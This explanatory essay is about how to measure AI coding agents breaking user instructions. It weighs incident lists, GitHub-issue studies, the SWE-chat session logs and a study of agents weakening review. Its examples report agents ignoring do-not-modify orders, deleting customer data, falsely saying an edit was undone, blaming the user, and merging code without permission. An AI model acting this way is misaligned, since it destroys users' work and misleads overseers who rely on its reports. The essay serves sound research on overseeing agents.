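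Makers of protective tools also compile lists of incidents, and they benefit if the problem looks common and hard to solve by other means. SpecLock's *AI Rule Violation Hall of Fame* promotes a free program that checks commits against a project's rules. Each featured case comes with a paragraph on what SpecLock would have done. The headline count is 35 incidents, but the page lists 39 entries, one of which is a feature request. Some summaries, such as one about a batch rename that lost data, mention no broken rule.

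Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* advertises 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security software, including a product called Agent Guardian. The 188 cases also aren't a count of broken instructions, because an agent can cause damage without breaking any. Both companies' cases may still be accurate, but their commercial interest is a good reason to read the original reports instead of the summaries. SpecLock at least links to the original report for each of its cases.

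### How researchers mined GitHub issues

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched GitHub for harm that agents caused during ordinary work. They started with 19 AI coding systems and dropped six whose issue trackers were mostly about problems such as interface bugs. They collected 16,586 issues from the other 13 and used votes from three language models to filter them for relevance, which left 789 for people to read. The readers removed setup errors, feature requests and bugs without practical consequences, and confirmed 547 failures.

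The first author built the categories from earlier research and 118 of the issues. Two more annotators practised on 100 issues and then labelled separate test sets of 30 and 39. Their agreement with the first author scored 0.93 and 1.00, where 1 is complete agreement. This is good evidence that they applied the definitions consistently, but it doesn't show that the users' accounts were accurate.

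Of the 547 confirmed failures, 221 (40.4%) involved an agent breaking an explicit instruction, more than any other category. Destructive operations came second with 134 (24.5%), and one failure could belong to both. The 221 failures were 1.3% of all the issues collected, but neither percentage measures how often agents break instructions per session. The models discarded 95% of the issues before any person read them, so people never saw the cases that the models missed.

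*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* draws on a wider range of sources but covers only misuse of files. It uses 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, 205 of them from GitHub and the rest from forums, social media, blogs and a vulnerability database. The researchers defined the labels by hand using 100 of the reports, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed the agent's labels.

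Unfollowed instructions played a part in 56 of these reports, or 19%. The team labelled 38 as ignored instructions and 28 as instructions lost from the context, and 10 had both labels. The share is lower than 40.4%, probably partly because the collection includes 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet caused known harm. Many of these may involve no user instruction.

### Why 100 reports give no rate

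The number of public reports depends on the number of sessions (N), the chance that an agent breaks a rule in a session (b), and the chance that the user reports the breach (r). If each breach leads to at most one report,

reports = N × b × r, so b = reports / (N × r).

A tracker supplies only the number of reports. The same 100 reports fit very different breach rates.

| Sessions | Share of breaches reported | Breaches | Breach rate |
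|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100% | 100 | 1 in 1,000 sessions |
| 10 million | 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 sessions |
| 10 million | 100% | 100 | 1 in 100,000 sessions |
| 100 million | 100% | 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 sessions |

Vendors sometimes publish how many sessions they serve. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) sampled GitHub Copilot's records for June 2026 and counted 13 million sessions by 3.2 million users. Suppose those sessions had produced 100 reports of broken rules. The breach rate would be 1 in 130,000 sessions if users had reported every breach, but 1 in 130 if they had reported only one breach in a thousand. Dividing reports by sessions therefore gives only a minimum breach rate.

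Trends in complaints are just as hard to interpret. GitHub numbers issues and proposed code changes in one sequence. In Claude Code's tracker, a complaint from 30 September 2025 is number 8,549, and a complaint that agents had become less obedient since about 4 April 2026 is number 44,246. About 80% of everything in the tracker when the second complaint was filed was therefore roughly six months old or less. If use of Claude Code grew at a similar pace, complaints about broken rules would have multiplied even if agents were as obedient as before.

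### Other weaknesses of complaints

Users are more likely to report serious harm than a minor annoyance. A developer whose agent ignores a naming rule usually corrects the agent in the chat and carries on. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved losses that users couldn't recover. Tang and colleagues, who studied objections that developers typed during their sessions, classed the damage as hard to reverse in only 11 of 16,118 episodes, or 0.07%. The two teams defined damage differently, but that can't plausibly explain so large a gap.

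Sometimes the agent appears to have written the complaint itself. One that Al Hasan and Biswas examined says "User explicitly instructed" the agent not to modify existing code. Few people refer to themselves as "User", so an AI model may have drafted it. If it was the same agent, the complaint has the same weaknesses as any agent's account of its own failure. Al Hasan and Biswas explain another failure partly by quoting the agent's statement that it had "tried to blame the user".

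Causes are hard to establish from user reports, which Al Hasan and Biswas found often omit the exact prompts and rarely include a record of what happened inside the agent. They still attributed 44.6% of the failures to the agent giving an instruction too little priority. They also checked 15 cases to see whether the model or the software around it was at fault, and blamed the model in nine and the software in six, a result they treat as preliminary.

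Rule files are often missing too. SpecLock quotes or paraphrases individual rules but doesn't reproduce any of the files. Its entry for a complaint titled "Claude Code is TOTALLY DESTRUCTIVE" says only that "the rules existed", so a reader can't tell whether the file had the right name, contradicted itself, or covered what the agent did.

Duplicate reports can make a count too high. The PocketOS deletion was one event, but it appears in its founder's post, the hosting company's reply, many news articles and the AI Incident Database. Both research teams removed duplicates from their own collections, but both drew on GitHub complaints about Claude Code, so adding their counts of 547 and 290 could count some events twice. Removing duplicates can also make a count too low. Al Hasan and Biswas dropped issues that maintainers had marked as duplicates, and maintainers often use that label for reports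 from separate users who hit the same fault. If ten users' agents ignore the same kind of rule, that is ten breaches, but the tracker may keep only one issue open.

Many GitHub projects use a program that closes issues after a period without activity. SpecLock describes one complaint about destructive operations as having no comments, which is the kind of issue such a program would close. A closed issue therefore doesn't necessarily mean that anyone fixed the fault, and a fall in the number of open issues doesn't necessarily mean that agents are behaving better.

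The press favours dramatic cases, such as the PocketOS deletion, which came with a confession. Developers may learn more about how ask-first orders fail from the unrequested change to a smart meter, but it makes a duller story. Coverage can also lead people to report breaches they would otherwise have ignored, which would make the problem seem to grow after every famous case.

### What complaints do well

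One well-documented case proves that a failure can happen, even if no agent fails that way in a benchmark. Replit and Railway, for example, both confirmed that an agent had deleted a customer's data. The most trustworthy cases have this kind of confirmation or a log that others can inspect.

Complaints can also give the order of events, which a compliance rate leaves out. In the "User explicitly instructed" complaint, a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live web service without modifying anything. According to the complaint, the agent edited a configuration file and the system failed to start. The agent then said that it had undone the edit and that a file comparison showed no changes, but the edit was still there. A benchmark that scored only the finished code would record the failure but not the agent's false claims, which made the fault harder to find.

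Issue trackers and forums are especially useful for finding kinds of failure that nobody has thought to test. Users in SpecLock's list describe a file-reading tool that cut off an instruction file and silently dropped its rules, instructions from a connected server that overrode CLAUDE.md, and subagents that never received the main agent's stored rules. Researchers can turn each of these into a controlled test. Al Hasan and Biswas found that the three most common failures in their GitHub sample had barely appeared in the 185 research papers they reviewed. Their review ended in December 2025, before many of the experiments on disobedience came out.

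Some harm also appears too late for any benchmark to catch. In one reported case, an agent set up an expensive cloud database for a small data set, and the developer noticed six months later, when the bill reached $2,400.

### Session logs and SWE-chat

Session logs include work that went well, so researchers can calculate rates from them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest public collection. Developers contribute by installing a logging tool from Entire.io and publishing the logs with their code. The logs contain the user's prompts and the agent's replies and commands, and they link each session to the code the developer committed.

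The collection's first release, in April 2026, had about 6,000 sessions with 63,000 prompts, according to an earlier version of *SWE-chat*. By September, the collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions, 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls from 707 repositories. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code.

In the Claude Code sessions of the September version, users pushed back after 45.7% of turns, where a turn is one prompt and the agent's response to it. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. All three rates stayed fairly stable from January to September.

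The 3% figure suggests that agents rarely check what the user wants, but it doesn't measure how often they obey orders to ask first, because most turns probably had no such order in force. It also appears to count only uses of Claude Code's question tool, so it may miss questions the agent asked in ordinary replies.

Despite this pushback, most sessions seem to have gone reasonably well. A language model rated each session's success from 0 to 100 and scored 87.5% of them 50 or higher. Developers kept 59.4% of the code that agents wrote.

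However, the sample is far from typical. It includes only public projects whose developers chose to share their logs, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. If a user abandons the agent's work, the log is not collected. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 30% of all sessions had been abandoned and scored zero, the average success score would fall from 73.2 to 51.2. The missing sessions matter most for destructive commands, because a session in which the agent wrecks the project is unlikely to end in a commit.

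Bug fixing and setup account for over 65% of the failures that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed. They conclude that giving an agent the power to change things makes a breakdown more likely, but developers might also use agents for these jobs more often. Complaints leave this question open, while prompts help answer it by showing how often developers request each kind of work. In SWE-chat, debugging made up 12.1% of prompts and connecting systems made up less. This gives Al Hasan and Biswas's conclusion some support, although the two teams used different categories and studied different users.

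### Why pushback isn't a broken rule

Baumann and colleagues counted a prompt as pushback if the user corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. The examples in their instructions to the labelling model include "I said X not Y", which may well follow a broken order, but also "I get a 404 now", which reports a bug, and "actually, let's do X instead", which means the user has changed their mind.

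Pushback appeared in 74% of prompts for user interface work, one of the highest rates. People often can't say exactly how a page should look until they see it, so much of this pushback is probably normal revision.

The labels are also unreliable. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, classified which prompts were pushback, and its labels matched the human ones on 79 of 100. Two people working separately had agreed 94% of the time. Counting pushback also misses any violation the user didn't notice.

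The rate is much lower under a stricter definition. Tang and colleagues looked for episodes in which the agent had gone against what the developer asked for or clearly wanted, and discarded those that the conversation didn't support. They found about 5 episodes per 100 user messages in terminal sessions, more than two-thirds of which came from SWE-chat's first release. About half of the episodes involved a broken constraint, or roughly 2.5 per 100 messages, compared with 46 for pushback. The gap is partly due to the fact that one episode can include several objections.

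A share can mislead even when the total is known. In the same data, code editor sessions had a higher rate of broken constraints than terminal sessions, at roughly 4 per 100 messages, although broken constraints made up only 32% of their episodes, compared with 49% in terminal sessions. The rate was higher because editor sessions had more episodes overall, about 13 per 100 messages. Tang and colleagues also found that broken constraints grew as a share of all episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of episodes fell, so agents may have broken fewer constraints per message as the share rose.

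Across both kinds of session, the team found about 6,200 episodes with a broken constraint in 20,574 sessions, or about three for every ten sessions. Many were minor, such as ignoring a request to reuse an existing to-do list. Eleven episodes, or about 1 in 1,900 sessions, involved damage that was hard to reverse. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 3,700. The severity ratings are also uncertain, because the model that made them matched the experts only 64% of the time.

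*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organization Transluce, used many of the same logs and reported a much higher figure for a different kind of serious breach. It examined 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and Transluce's own work for agents that weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission, for example by merging code into a project's main version. Transluce used Claude Opus 5 to judge the sessions and had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against every verdict of "severe" before it could stand.

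Severe cases occurred in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, or about 1 in 53. A case could count as severe because the agent was blatant, even if it did no lasting damage and the user didn't object. The measure also leaves out breaches unrelated to review, such as deleting a forbidden folder. The rates of 1 in 53 and 1 in 1,900 therefore don't contradict each other, but neither measures how often agents break do-not-touch orders.

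### What data would settle it

A vendor could measure that rate by letting outside researchers examine a random sample of all its sessions, including private and abandoned ones. For each session, the researchers would need everything the model received, every command it ran and the state of the files and databases afterwards. They could then list the rules and orders in force, count the occasions when the agent could have broken each one, and calculate the number of breaches per occasion.

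Destructive breaches are probably too rare to find by reading a few thousand sessions. If they occur in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, a million sessions would contain about 100. A program could search that many logs for risky commands and pass the matches to human reviewers. The reviewers would also have to read a random sample of the remaining sessions, because an agent can destroy data with a command that the program doesn't recognize.

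Researchers could also use the same sample to estimate what share of breaches users report. If they found 200 breaches and could match four of them to a public complaint, the reporting rate would be about 2%. They could then use complaints to estimate breaches in other months, as long as users kept reporting at the same rate. Vendors already have some of the necessary records. The study of Copilot covered 13 million sessions, and *Wink* (2026) describes a code editor in which users can mark an agent's work with "Dislike". The editor's developers reviewed the disliked sessions and used "Did Not Follow Instructions" as one of their categories.
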